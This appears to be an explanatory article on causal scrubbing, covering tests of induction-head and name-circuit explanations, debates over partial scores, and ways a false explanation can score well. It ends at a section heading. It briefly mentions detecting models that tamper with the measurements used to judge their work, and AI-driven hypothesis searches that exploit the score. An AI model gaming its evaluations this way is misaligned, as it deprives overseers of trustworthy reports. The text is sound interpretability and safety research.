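The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. The researchers used the attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as the previous-token head.

They wanted a dataset on which induction matters, so they drew up a list of tokens after which it usually helps. For every pair of neighbouring tokens A and B, they compared two simple predictors. One knew only p, the overall frequency with which B follows A. The other adjusted p according to the earlier text:

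$$P(B) = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta\,(m-n)\right)$$

Here m is the number of times B has followed A so far in the text, n is the number of times another token has followed A, β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose B normally follows A 1% of the time, but A has appeared twice so far in this text and B followed it both times. If β is 2, the probability rises to 36%. Token A went on the list if the second predictor's average loss was lower than the first's by more than a small threshold.

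The tests scored only predictions made right after a listed token, whether or not induction helped in that passage. Scoring every token would have lowered the percentages.

As before, 0% is the loss when only the induction heads' outputs come from another text (0.213), and 100% is the original model's loss (0.160).

Each run used only two texts, the real one and one other, and the researchers kept the same pairs in every experiment to make the scores easier to compare. Apart from one late addition, the hypotheses concerned only which routes carry information that matters, and the other text supplied everything else. The researchers tested the three parts of the standard account separately and then together:

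- *Values* depend only on the token embedding, so whatever the first layer adds to them can come from the other text. This recovered 90%.
- *Queries* also depend only on the token embedding. This recovered 51%.
- *Keys* depend only on head 0.0, and only on what it copies from the previous token. The head's attention pattern came from the other text. This recovered 79%.
- *All three claims together* recovered 35%.

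The low scores didn't surprise the researchers. They had asked some of the people who wrote an earlier paper on induction heads to guess the results, and the guesses were roughly right. Specialists apparently expected the simple explanation to leave out a lot.

### Four refinements

The researchers then used the scores to find out what was missing.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
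|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads count, through their average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Three of those heads act as if they attended only to their own position | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

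The first refinement took into account that many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. This changes the current token's vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have learned to read the changed vector as well as the original. Some heads also attend a fair amount to the previous token. The new hypothesis let information about these two tokens pass through all eight first-layer heads, but took the attention patterns from the other text. The induction heads could then use what the first layer does on average, but not how its attention varies from text to text.

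The second refinement allowed for longer matches. If the text contains X A B and later X A, the repeated X makes B more likely to come next. The researchers therefore let queries and keys use the current token and the two before it, which was the shortest window that captured nearly all of the effect.

The third refinement dealt with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which attend to copies of the current token. An attention pattern from another text points to the wrong places, because the copies are in different positions in that text. The researchers let these three heads and head 0.0 run normally on the real text for the queries and keys. This gave the highest score, 91%, but the hypothesis no longer specified what the four heads do.

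The fourth refinement restored some of that detail with the a = b + (a − b) rewrite described earlier. The real text supplied what each of the three heads would output if it attended only to its own position, and the other text supplied the error. Applying this to the queries recovered 97%, one point less than letting the heads run normally. Most of the overall fall from 91% to 86% came from the keys, where head 0.0 again got its attention pattern from another text.

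Redwood preferred this hypothesis to the third because it is more specific. Leaving more of the network unchanged can always raise a hypothesis's score, so a specific explanation that scores 86% can be better than a vague one that scores 91%.

A supplementary experiment examined cases where head 0.0 doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for instance, the apostrophe can take up two tokens, and at "ve" the head attends to "I" instead. The researchers labelled a position atypical if it followed part of a curly quotation mark or apostrophe, or the word "a" or "an", or if the current token was a full stop or "to". They then let the head's attention at each position come from any text with the same label at that position. This raised the score for the keys to 94% and the combined score to 89%. The researchers called the rule clearly somewhat wrong, since the atypical cases differ among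 themselves.

In all six experiments, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 36%, and the measured score was 35%. The three sets of swaps therefore seem to lower the score roughly independently. If this held for larger explanations, an account with ten parts that each recovered 90% would recover only 35% overall.

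### Scoring each prediction separately

These percentages compare average losses, so predictions that improve can offset predictions that get worse. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested similar hypotheses on a model of the same design, using path patching and a stricter score. They measured the absolute change in loss on every token, so improvements counted against a hypothesis as much as deteriorations did. They also used unfiltered web text.

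The standard account scored 28.2% on this measure. Letting information about the relevant tokens pass through the other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%, and widening the window to three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

To find out what was still missing from the hypothesis, the researchers looked at individual tokens. One text mentioned "Newport Folk" and later "Newport" again. The original model predicted "Folk", but the text continued with "Jazz". The patched model was worse at induction, so it had a lower loss on this token. In an average over tokens, that lower loss would have counted in the hypothesis's favor.

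The researchers found that head 1.5 also does what they called *parroting*: it makes the model more likely to predict any token that has already appeared, whatever came before that token. The hypothesis with the three-token window explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only about 46% on tokens where it helps to copy any earlier token. Adding the routes that head 1.5 needs for parroting to the hypothesis brought the overall score to 73.5%.

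The heads also do things other than induction, and a hypothesis that describes only induction can't account for them. So part of the original shortfall didn't come from a mistake about induction.

### The circuit that picks the right name

Alexandre Variengien ran a similar test on a circuit that he and others had found in GPT-2 small (Wang et al.). The model uses this circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John.

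Each run used two prompts, a normal sentence and one with the same template but random names. Routes in the circuit received the normal sentence, and all others received the one with random names. Variengien measured the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

The first experiment kept only the circuit's attention heads, and specified which of each head's inputs (query, key or value) mattered and at which token positions. The MLP layers could be part of any of these paths, since the original work had treated them as black boxes. The scrubbed model retained 50% of the original logit difference.

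The second experiment limited the MLP layers much more. Heads in the circuit could influence one another only directly. The name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, could get their keys and values at the two names only through the first MLP layer. Variengien allowed every route from the start of the network for some inputs whose origin the circuit did not explain, such as the queries of the heads that detect the repeated name. The score fell to 22%.

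The results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien used 100 examples, which gives each average a standard error of about six points, so the averages are informative even though the score on any one prompt is not. He suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model.

The same circuit had scored 87% in the original work. Variengien gave two reasons for the difference. The earlier test replaced activations outside the circuit with averages, which did less damage here than resampling. It also tested heads rather than routes, so information could pass between any two heads in the circuit, even along a connection that the explanation did not include. For example, the name mover heads could read the output of the induction heads directly, which causal scrubbing prevented.

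The new test was lenient in one respect. A sentence with random names still repeats a name in the usual place, so the routes outside the circuit could still carry that information. Wang and colleagues had already run into this problem with their first method, which averaged activations over prompts of the same kind. Disabling the heads that detect the repetition seemed to do little harm, because the averages still contained the information that some name had occurred twice.

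Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as he had thought, but the scores weren't low enough to make him seriously question the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of routes for describing how the model does the task, but that many other routes also matter and nobody can describe them briefly.

### The dispute over partial scores

A few months after causal scrubbing was published, Buck Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret its scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored around 95%. Redwood's scores were well below that, so he considered its explanations partially correct, but he didn't know how useful a partially correct explanation was. He found it plausible both that they were already good enough to help make AI systems safe and that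 they were too incomplete to be useful.

He proposed judging explanations by what researchers can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms it uses. Researchers could still use the scrubbing score as a target while searching for explanations. He compared this to training language models, which developers optimise to predict text but judge largely by whether they write plausible text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left open how accurate an explanation must be before it helps find inputs that fool a model.

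The name circuit offers some evidence. According to the explanation, the model finds the right name by looking for the one that hasn't been repeated, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name too. One prompt introduces David and Elizabeth, mentions David again in a remark about his day, and ends where the model should name David as the person Elizabeth gives a bone to.

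With prompts like this, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence. The researchers used an explanation that scored between 22% and 50% to find this weakness after about an hour's thought. But they admitted that they could have found it by trial and error without knowing the circuit, so finding it is weak evidence that the explanation was useful.

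In a written debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Shlegeris returned to the question of how much of a model's performance an explanation has to recover. The debate included Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood. Greenblatt suggested about 99% for large models.

The reasoning depends on two good language models scoring almost the same on this kind of scale. Suppose a trivial predictor has a loss of 7.0, a strong model has 2.0 and a somewhat weaker model has 2.1. Measured from the trivial predictor, the weaker model recovers 98% of the strong model's performance. An explanation of the strong model could therefore score 98% while covering only what the weaker model can do. The Redwood side estimated that the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was roughly this small, though they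 had not checked the figures carefully. An explanation that scores 90% might then leave out all the abilities that make a new model dangerous.

Nanda called this a compelling point but doubted that explanations need a score close to 99%. He expected models to consist largely of simple rules that interact in complicated ways, which would make such a score nearly unattainable. He also thought that part of any shortfall comes from the test itself. A resampled activation can introduce strange information, and replacing an activation with an average can disrupt layer normalisation. One head may also normally cancel part of another head's output. Greenblatt's side replied that the damage might mean the explanation was wrong. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half of a model's performance came from a different algorithm.

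Nanda's best example at the time was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of tokens the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. Researchers he supervised had tested it on ordinary text, not just on suitable examples. Restricting the head to this job preserved 77% of its effect, and a more specific account of how it chooses the tokens preserved 30–40%. His opponents did not think 30–40% was enough for a complete explanation, and thought the standard might have to be closer to "many nines of reliability".

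Any such threshold depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a loss of 5, for example, even the standard account of induction heads would have scored 99.3%. Greenblatt's 99% refers to explanations of a whole model, with a very simple predictor as the baseline, so it can't serve as a pass mark for a test that begins with nearly all of the model intact.

Readers of the debate disagreed about how discouraging this was. John Wentworth considered 99% a sensible everyday standard for finding a small set of variables through which one part of a network affects another, a more modest goal than a full explanation. A researcher could then rule out many other influences, even without knowing how those variables work. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research already attempts this, and that the difficulty is reaching 99% with a small circuit.

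### Redwood's retrospective and the method's adoption

Shlegeris drew a firmer conclusion in a retrospective after the debate. He still considered the scrubbing score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, but thought the research had mainly produced negative results. Induction heads had turned out to be more complicated than many people claimed, and the results on the name circuit were mediocre. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later, and he was glad it had.

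He thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that interpretability research wasn't going to. He therefore no longer considered measuring faithfulness very important. He recommended that researchers who work with a model's internals compare methods on practical tasks, such as training a strong model well with labels from a weaker one, or detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements that people use to judge its work.

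He thought causal scrubbing had attracted few users partly because it is moderately annoying to program and makes explanations look bad, which gives researchers little incentive to use it. He also thought the field cared little about whether explanations were faithful, and that Redwood had not persuaded many people that a low score means an explanation has an important flaw.

Lawrence Chan, another of the method's developers, agreed that the low scores had discouraged people but disputed that the method had been used so little. He listed several successes with very small models. In his own scrubbing tests of networks that do modular addition and similar arithmetic, the explanation of modular addition held up quite well. Other researchers had used tests of this kind to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges.

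One reader asked whether Shlegeris also considered it hopeless to find a small circuit and use it for a practical task without explaining what its parts mean. Another participant thought his pessimism was about explanations that people can fully understand. The distinction matters for interpreting Redwood's results because most of the induction hypotheses and both tests of the name circuit concerned only the routes that information takes.

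The published scores are better evidence that researchers have not yet found accurate explanations of language-model behaviours than that they never will. Redwood had tried the method on very few of these behaviours, and for one of them, a few refinements raised the score from 35% to 86%. But each refinement made the explanation longer, even though the model had only 16 heads. If explanations of large models keep growing in this way, they may become accurate only when they are too long for anyone to understand.

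### Recent tests in the same spirit

*The Key Handoff* (September 2026) used causal scrubbing to choose between rival explanations of how three hybrid language models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, look up information in their prompts. The researchers transplanted an internal state from one prompt into another and recorded how this changed the scores of seven candidate answers. They wanted to know whether the state mattered because of the key it represented, the answer stored under that key, or the row in which the two appeared.

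To find out, they replaced the transplanted state with states from other prompts that shared one of these three things and differed in the other two. They measured how well each replacement preserved the effect of the original transplant:

$$\text{preservation} = -\frac{1}{7}\left\lVert \Delta_{\text{replacement}} - \Delta_{\text{original}} \right\rVert^2$$

Each Δ lists the changes in the seven scores, minus their average, so a perfect match gives 0 and a worse match gives a negative number. In all three models, states that shared the key preserved the effect better than states that shared the answer or the row.

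This tests what a state represents, which the experiments on the name circuit did not attempt. It also avoids some of the trouble with partial scores, since the researchers could compare three explanations of the same state without deciding what counts as a good score, though the best of the three can still be incomplete.

The recent paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* examines circuits that seemed unusually easy to understand, in models where as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task when all other activations were fixed at their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

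Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories, and argued in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) that the search can produce circuits that misrepresent the model. The smaller circuits mostly reappeared, but four checks gave him reason to distrust them:

- *A nonsense task.* Drori asked for a circuit that continued a sentence about a boy with "is" and a sentence about a girl with "when". The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.
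- *Missing attention.* In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name in the sentence. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the circuit kept only value nodes that responded almost exclusively to names.
- *Changed roles.* One node had negative activations on female names in the circuit but positive activations on male names in the original model. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the original.
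- *Wrong predictions on new sentences.* In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits did this, and then failed when both names had the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of those sentences.

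The last check is a practical test of the kind Shlegeris recommended, and it exposed a false explanation that had done well on its own data. Drori points out that his results don't count against weight-sparse training itself. He replaced activations outside the circuit with zeros because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. A commenter with experience of similar experiments had usually found that averages gave smaller circuits.

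Part of the problem was layer normalisation. Removing most of the nodes makes the activations smaller, so the final normalisation step magnifies whatever remains. A few nodes that contributed only slightly to the right answer in the original model can then determine the output. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well. Fixing the factors made the circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it did not solve the problem. He thought the field needed a good measure of faithfulness, and that ideas like causal scrubbing were on the right track but possibly too strict.

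In the discussion of his post, a researcher who had seen similar failures suggested a cause. If a search can remove any combination of nodes from a large network, it can find one whose removal happens to push the output towards the right answer. The researcher proposed choosing the nodes to keep, then letting an adversary choose which of the others to remove. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same whichever nodes the adversary removes.

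*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a similar standard to a model's weights. The method splits each weight matrix into components and estimates which of them matter on a given input. Ideally, removing any combination of the unimportant components should leave the output unchanged. Checking every combination is impossible in practice, because even 20 unimportant components, each present or absent, give about a million combinations. The method instead tries random combinations and uses gradient ascent to search for those whose removal changes the output most.

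Causal scrubbing also makes many random replacements at once, but it averages the results, so a rare combination that causes a severe failure has little effect on the score. An adversary would look for that combination, but it can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on a particular input. The researcher who replied to Drori therefore made the adversary choose a single plan for a whole batch of inputs.

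## How a false explanation can pass

If causal scrubbing gives a low score, some swap that the hypothesis permitted hurt the model's performance, so part of the hypothesis must be wrong. A high score is weaker evidence because false hypotheses can make true predictions, as Buck Shlegeris noted in a reply to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. Redwood Research described several ways this can happen when it published the method, and other researchers later found more.

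### Twenty-four orders of addition

A test of explanations is hard to check on a trained network, because nobody knows for certain what the right explanation is. In *Practical Pitfalls*, Scheurer and colleagues therefore ran Redwood's code on small artificial graphs they had built. For each graph, they wrote down the true hypothesis, altered it in a known way and compared the scores.

Their first graph adds four random digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. They tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits. Swapping the first two digits doesn't change what any node computes, so the true order and the one that starts with x₁ + x₀ should both score perfectly, and both had a mean squared error of about 0. Shuffled labels gave an error of 68.2, and the other orders had larger errors the more steps they got wrong.

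A wrong order raises the loss. If a hypothesis starts with x₃ + x₂, for example, the node that really adds x₀ and x₁ may get its activation from any input with the same x₂ + x₃, so its value is random. A random digit has a variance of 8.25, so replacing the sum of two digits with the sum of two other random digits produces an average squared error of 4 × 8.25 = 33, about half the loss from shuffled labels.

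In this experiment the score ranked the hypotheses sensibly. The graph also made no errors of its own, which turns out to matter.

### Features that coincide in the data

Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation graph only to sort inputs into equivalence classes. If two features always agree on the dataset, they give the same classes, swaps and score, so the test can't distinguish them.

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, for example, uses sentences that each contain one male and one female name, so the first name's gender determines the second's. A researcher could claim that a node records the gender of the second name when it records the gender of the first, and the false claim would get the same score as the true one. Drori's own search for circuits, which didn't use causal scrubbing, often made this mistake. In 100 runs it found 77 circuits that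 did well on these sentences, but many of them were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

The features don't have to coincide exactly. Suppose a network's answer is always right and depends on a yes-or-no feature A, but the researcher claims that it depends on B. Each feature is true half the time, and they disagree on a fraction e of the inputs, whether B is true or false. The scrubbed model takes its answer from another input with the same value of B, and A differs between the two inputs with probability 2e(1 − e). On a scale from chance (50% accuracy) to the original model (100%), the false hypothesis scores

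$$1 - 4e(1-e) = (1-2e)^2$$

which is the square of the correlation between A and B. If the features disagree on 5% of inputs, the score is 81%. If they disagree on 1%, it is 96%. In the parenthesis model, confusing equal count with start-and-count cost only five percentage points.

Redwood calls this a common way for a hypothesis to be partly correct, and says how much it matters depends on how reliable the explanation has to be. The wrong feature may do almost as well as the right one if the aim is to explain performance on similar data, but it can fail badly on new data. Researchers can fix this by adding inputs on which the features differ, but they must first suspect that there is another feature.

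### A claim that is too vague

Another of the artificial graphs takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. Scheurer and colleagues tested the hypothesis that it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The two comparisons always agree on these digits, so the scrubbed loss was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels.

The hypothesis is technically correct, because its single node covers only the result of the comparison. But when a function has an obvious algorithm, a reader can easily mistake "x₀ is greater than x₁" for a description of the steps of the computation.

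The difference could matter on other inputs. One reader pointed out that the two comparisons agree only if both numbers have the same sign. For example, 2 is greater than −3, but ½ is not less than −⅓. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is only as reassuring as "the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

Shlegeris addressed this kind of problem by splitting the claim into steps, as he did with Quicksort and Mergesort. This works if the wrong steps allow a harmful swap, as they did for the network that took the larger of two numbers. Scheurer and colleagues agree that the solution is a more specific hypothesis and don't regard the vague one as a failure of the method.

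Splitting the claim wouldn't help with the reciprocals, though. Suppose the researcher gives x₀ and x₁ their own nodes and pairs them with the nodes that compute 1/x₀ and 1/x₁. Two inputs have the same x₀ exactly when they have the same 1/x₀, so every permitted swap leaves the activation unchanged and the loss is still 0. The researcher can find the mistake only by testing inputs outside the original range, such as negative numbers.

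Tools that produce explanations automatically can hide steps in a similar way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines transcoders that can write to several later layers at once. In a small logical model with a known mechanism, these transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections. The result matched the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps. A researcher who knew where to look could expose the omission by swapping an intermediate step's activation in the original model, which would change the output.

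### Gains and losses that cancel

Unlike a vague hypothesis, which still describes the right outputs, some hypotheses pass even though they get the outputs wrong. Scheurer and colleagues built two examples in which this happens because the swaps improve the network's performance on some inputs exactly as much as they worsen it on others.

In one example, the input is two bits and the label is 1 if the bits differ. The model always returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing therefore runs the model on another input with the same second bit and a random first bit.

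| Input | Label | Model's output | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The average error is ½ before and after the swaps. The measured value was 0.51 because of sampling noise. Scheurer and colleagues describe this as recovering 100% of the loss. Strictly, the loss recovered is undefined, because shuffled labels also give an error of ½ and the formula divides by the difference between that error and the original one, which is zero.

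Their other example avoids this problem because the model does much better than chance. The input is three random digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the label is the sum of all four numbers. The model adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter, so scrubbing takes it from a random input:

- In half of the runs, the new last number equals the old one, and the error stays at 2.
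- In a quarter, −1 replaces 1. This cancels the model's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In a quarter, 1 replaces −1, which makes the mistake worse, and the error is 4.

The average is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. With squared error, which weights large mistakes more heavily, the average would rise from 4 to 6. But shuffled labels would give about 55.5, so the hypothesis would still recover 96%.

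Cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes. If the original loss is zero on every input, swaps can't lower it on some inputs to offset raising it on others. This is why the 24 orders of addition were a comparatively easy test. Scheurer and colleagues recommend caution with models that generalise poorly, and advise looking at individual examples instead of the average. In the example with the offset, the scrubbed error averages 1 on inputs that end in 1 and 3 on those that end in −1, which makes the problem obvious.

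A reader suggested averaging the absolute change in loss, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did with induction heads. In the offset example, this gives 1 instead of 0. It can still miss two changes that cancel on the same input.

Another reader explained why a component with no net effect on the loss could still be important. A leftover memorised rule might cause only harmless noise on the test data but ruin the model's performance on other data, and a rule that rarely helps on the test data might be crucial elsewhere. Shlegeris also wanted explanations that predict how a model generalises, but he didn't think they should need to reproduce random noise. Which of them is right depends on whether the effect is noise, and that can't be determined from the average loss.

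### Leaving out a circuit that suppresses a heuristic

Parts of a network can also cancel each other, with the same result on every input. Redwood gives the example of a network with a useful heuristic and another circuit that suppresses it. In GPT-2 small, a few *negative name mover* heads lower the score of the name that the name mover heads copy. This suppression may help when copying the name would be wrong, but on a dataset where copying is always right, it only makes the network's predictions worse.

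Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three groups of heads affect the difference between the score for the right name and the score for the wrong one:

| Group | Effect in the original model | Effect if the activation comes from a random sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | +3 | 0 |
| Other helpful heads | +1 | 0 |
| Suppressing heads | −1 | 0 |

The last column is zero because a random sentence usually contains other names, and the heads raise or lower the scores of those names instead. The original model has a score difference of 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. If a researcher claims that only the copying heads matter, the scrubbed model also has a difference of 3. The hypothesis passes even though it leaves out two groups of heads, one of which the model uses to find the right answer.

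A false explanation is more likely to pass when the dataset is narrow. Researchers usually choose examples on which the model performs the behaviour well, and a circuit that prevents mistakes is rarely needed on those examples.

### Errors drawn separately

Random draws can also make errors smaller. Suppose that a model's output contains two error terms, e₁ and e₂, that average zero. Their combined variance is

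$$\mathrm{Var}(e_1+e_2) = \mathrm{Var}(e_1) + \mathrm{Var}(e_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e_1,e_2)$$

The covariance measures how much the two errors vary together. If scrubbing draws them from different inputs, it removes this last term. When the errors normally cancel each other, the covariance is negative, so removing it raises the loss and alerts the researcher that something is missing. But removing it lowers the loss if the errors normally reinforce each other, which makes the hypothesis look better than it should.

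This is what happened when the interference in the neuron with two features was split into two separately drawn halves. There is no reason to stop at two. With n equal parts, the interference contributes only 2.68/n to the loss instead of 2.68:

| Parts drawn separately | Expected loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 109% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 116% |

None of these rewrites changes what the network computes. But with ten parts, the researcher could drop something that normally reduces the loss by 2.41 and still report 100%.

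A milder version of this problem occurred in Redwood's test on parentheses, where the score rose when the terms that feed head 2.1 came from several sequences. The researchers rejected that gain, but someone who saw only the final score would have had no reason to object.

### Putting the right answer into the hypothesis

Redwood's most extreme example uses a guessing game. Each question consists of a number and a setting, which is equally often EASY or HARD. The task is to give the last bit of the number's *hash*, a scrambled version of the number that is practically impossible to predict without doing the full calculation. The model can answer "0", "1" or "I don't know".

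| Setting | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The model can't compute hashes, so a guess is right half the time. Guessing earns an average of 0.5 points on EASY questions and −5 on HARD ones. The best strategy is to guess on EASY questions and say "I don't know" on HARD ones, which earns an average of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 points.

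A researcher proposes that the model outputs its usual guess on an EASY question and the right answer on a HARD one. The claim about HARD questions is completely false. The hypothesis has a single node, so causal scrubbing replaces each question with a random one that gives the node the same value, then uses the model's answer to the new question.

Suppose the reference is a HARD question whose right answer is 0. The node's value is 0, and two kinds of question match it:

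- *HARD questions whose right answer is 0.* The model says "I don't know" and earns 0 points.
- *EASY questions on which the model guesses 0.* It answers "0", which is the right answer to the reference question, and earns 10 points.

The two kinds are equally common, so the scrubbed model scores an average of 5 on HARD questions. It never answers one incorrectly.

On EASY questions it does worse than before. Half of the replacements are HARD, and the model says "I don't know". The other half are EASY questions with the same guess, which is right half the time. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model earns

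$$\frac{0.25 + 5}{2} = 2.625$$

which is more than ten times as much as the original model.

The extra points come from the researcher's own interpretation graph. To find a matching question, the algorithm has to run this graph, which computes the hash correctly. It then selects an EASY question on which the model's random guess happens to equal that bit, so the selection makes the guess correct.

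A score like this would look suspicious on its own, since it corresponds to 273% when shuffled labels are the baseline. But the same trick could offset another false claim that worsens the score by 2.375 points, and the total would then be exactly 0.25, the same as the original model's.

People are unlikely to write this hypothesis in good faith. The risk is greater if an algorithm or an AI system searches for hypotheses with high scores, because nothing in such a search would rule out these tricks. Redwood had this kind of search in mind as one use of causal scrubbing.

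### Letting an opponent add details

In these examples, the researcher has left out a relationship that would have made the score worse. Redwood proposes a remedy called *adversarial validation*, which it credits mostly to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). After a researcher proposes a hypothesis, an opponent tries to add details that considerably change the predicted performance. The hypothesis passes only if the opponent can't find any.

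The opponent uses the *join* of two hypotheses, which preserves every relationship that either of them preserves. Redwood defines it in two equivalent ways. In the first, the joined hypothesis allows a swap only if both original hypotheses allow it. In the second, which applies when the two interpretation graphs have the same shape, each node of the joined graph holds a pair of values, one from each graph, and two inputs are interchangeable only if they agree on both.

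In the hash game, the opponent can add that the model's output depends on the setting. A HARD question can then be replaced only by another HARD question, the model always says "I don't know" to it, and the average falls from 2.625 to 0.25. The same approach works on most of the other examples:

| Example | Measure | Original model | False hypothesis | After the opponent's addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
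| Hash game | average points | 0.25 | 2.625 | 0.25 |
| Interference in two halves | expected loss | 3.27 | 1.93 | 3.27 |
| Missing suppressing heads | score difference | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| First bit or second bit | average error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sum with an offset | average error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the interference case, the opponent requires both halves to come from the same input. In the case of the suppressing heads, the opponent adds them to the explanation, and the score difference drops to 3 − 1 = 2. The researcher learns that the model must have another way of finding the right name.

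In the two-bit example, the opponent adds that the first bit matters too, but only when the second bit is 1. Inputs 01 and 11 must then keep their own activations, so the model stays wrong on both. Inputs 00 and 10 can still replace each other, so the model is now wrong half the time on these two inputs, where it used to be right. The swaps no longer correct any errors but still introduce new ones, so the average error rises to 0.75.

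No join exposes the sum with an offset. Whatever the opponent adds, −1 replaces 1 as often as 1 replaces −1, so errors of 0 and 4 remain equally common. This example illustrates a disagreement in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*. Shlegeris suggested testing a hypothesis with the worst set of swaps it allows, and thought this was equivalent to letting an opponent choose a join. Another participant replied that the worst set can be a harsher test than any join, because an opponent could replace every activation in a class with the same one. In the offset example, an opponent who always sets the last number to 1 raises the average error from 2 to 3.

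Looking only at the worst case would therefore catch more false hypotheses, but a co-author of the study replied to Shlegeris that it would probably give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. The activations would also lose their usual spread, which the original algorithm preserves, so an approximately correct hypothesis might fail because of one unusual activation.

Neither version helps when features coincide in the data, because adding the true feature doesn't rule out any swaps. They also don't help with vague claims. If a hypothesis permits no swaps, the opponent has nothing to restrict, so researchers would still need some way to reward specific explanations.

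Redwood considers incompatible rewrites of the network to be the main unsolved problem. Suppose the network adds three numbers. The researcher writes this as (x₀ + x₁) + x₂, and the opponent wants to make a claim about x₀ + (x₁ + x₂). Both graphs compute the same total, so both rewrites are legitimate. But the researcher's graph has no node for x₁ + x₂, and the opponent's has none for x₀ + x₁, so there are no matching nodes whose values could form a pair. Someone could resolve this small example by hand, but nobody had a general method for large networks, where researchers rely heavily on such rewrites. ARC had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

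Even if the procedure worked, the explanations that passed it would probably be too complicated for people to understand. Redwood hoped that other AI systems or ordinary programs could still use them.

### Why a perfect checker is unlikely

Redwood considered whether causal scrubbing could check explanations as reliably as proof checkers such as Lean and Coq check mathematics, and concluded that it can't. The method treats any relationship that the hypothesis leaves out as if it didn't exist. This is unsafe because ignoring a relationship can make the model perform better as well as worse, as several of the examples above show.

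Redwood suspects that other methods have the same problem. It compares explanations of networks to *defeasible* reasoning, in which a good argument, unlike a valid mathematical proof, may later lose to a better one against its conclusion. For example, the claim that only the copying heads matter is well supported until somebody points out the suppressing heads.

Redwood also guesses that no efficient algorithm can reject every false explanation, because the task is probably *NP-hard*. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including many for which nobody knows a fast method.

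Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs "true" only if the inputs satisfy a certain logical formula. The dataset has two examples, one with every input "yes" and one with every input "no", and the network outputs "false" on both. A researcher claims that none of the 100 inputs matters, and that each can come from either example independently of the others.

The scrubbed model may then receive any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. The claim is false if even one of them satisfies the formula. Deciding whether one does is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. If only a few combinations satisfy the formula, random draws will almost certainly miss them and the hypothesis will recover 100%. To refute the hypothesis, an opponent would have to find one of those combinations.

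## How causal scrubbing differs from other causal tests

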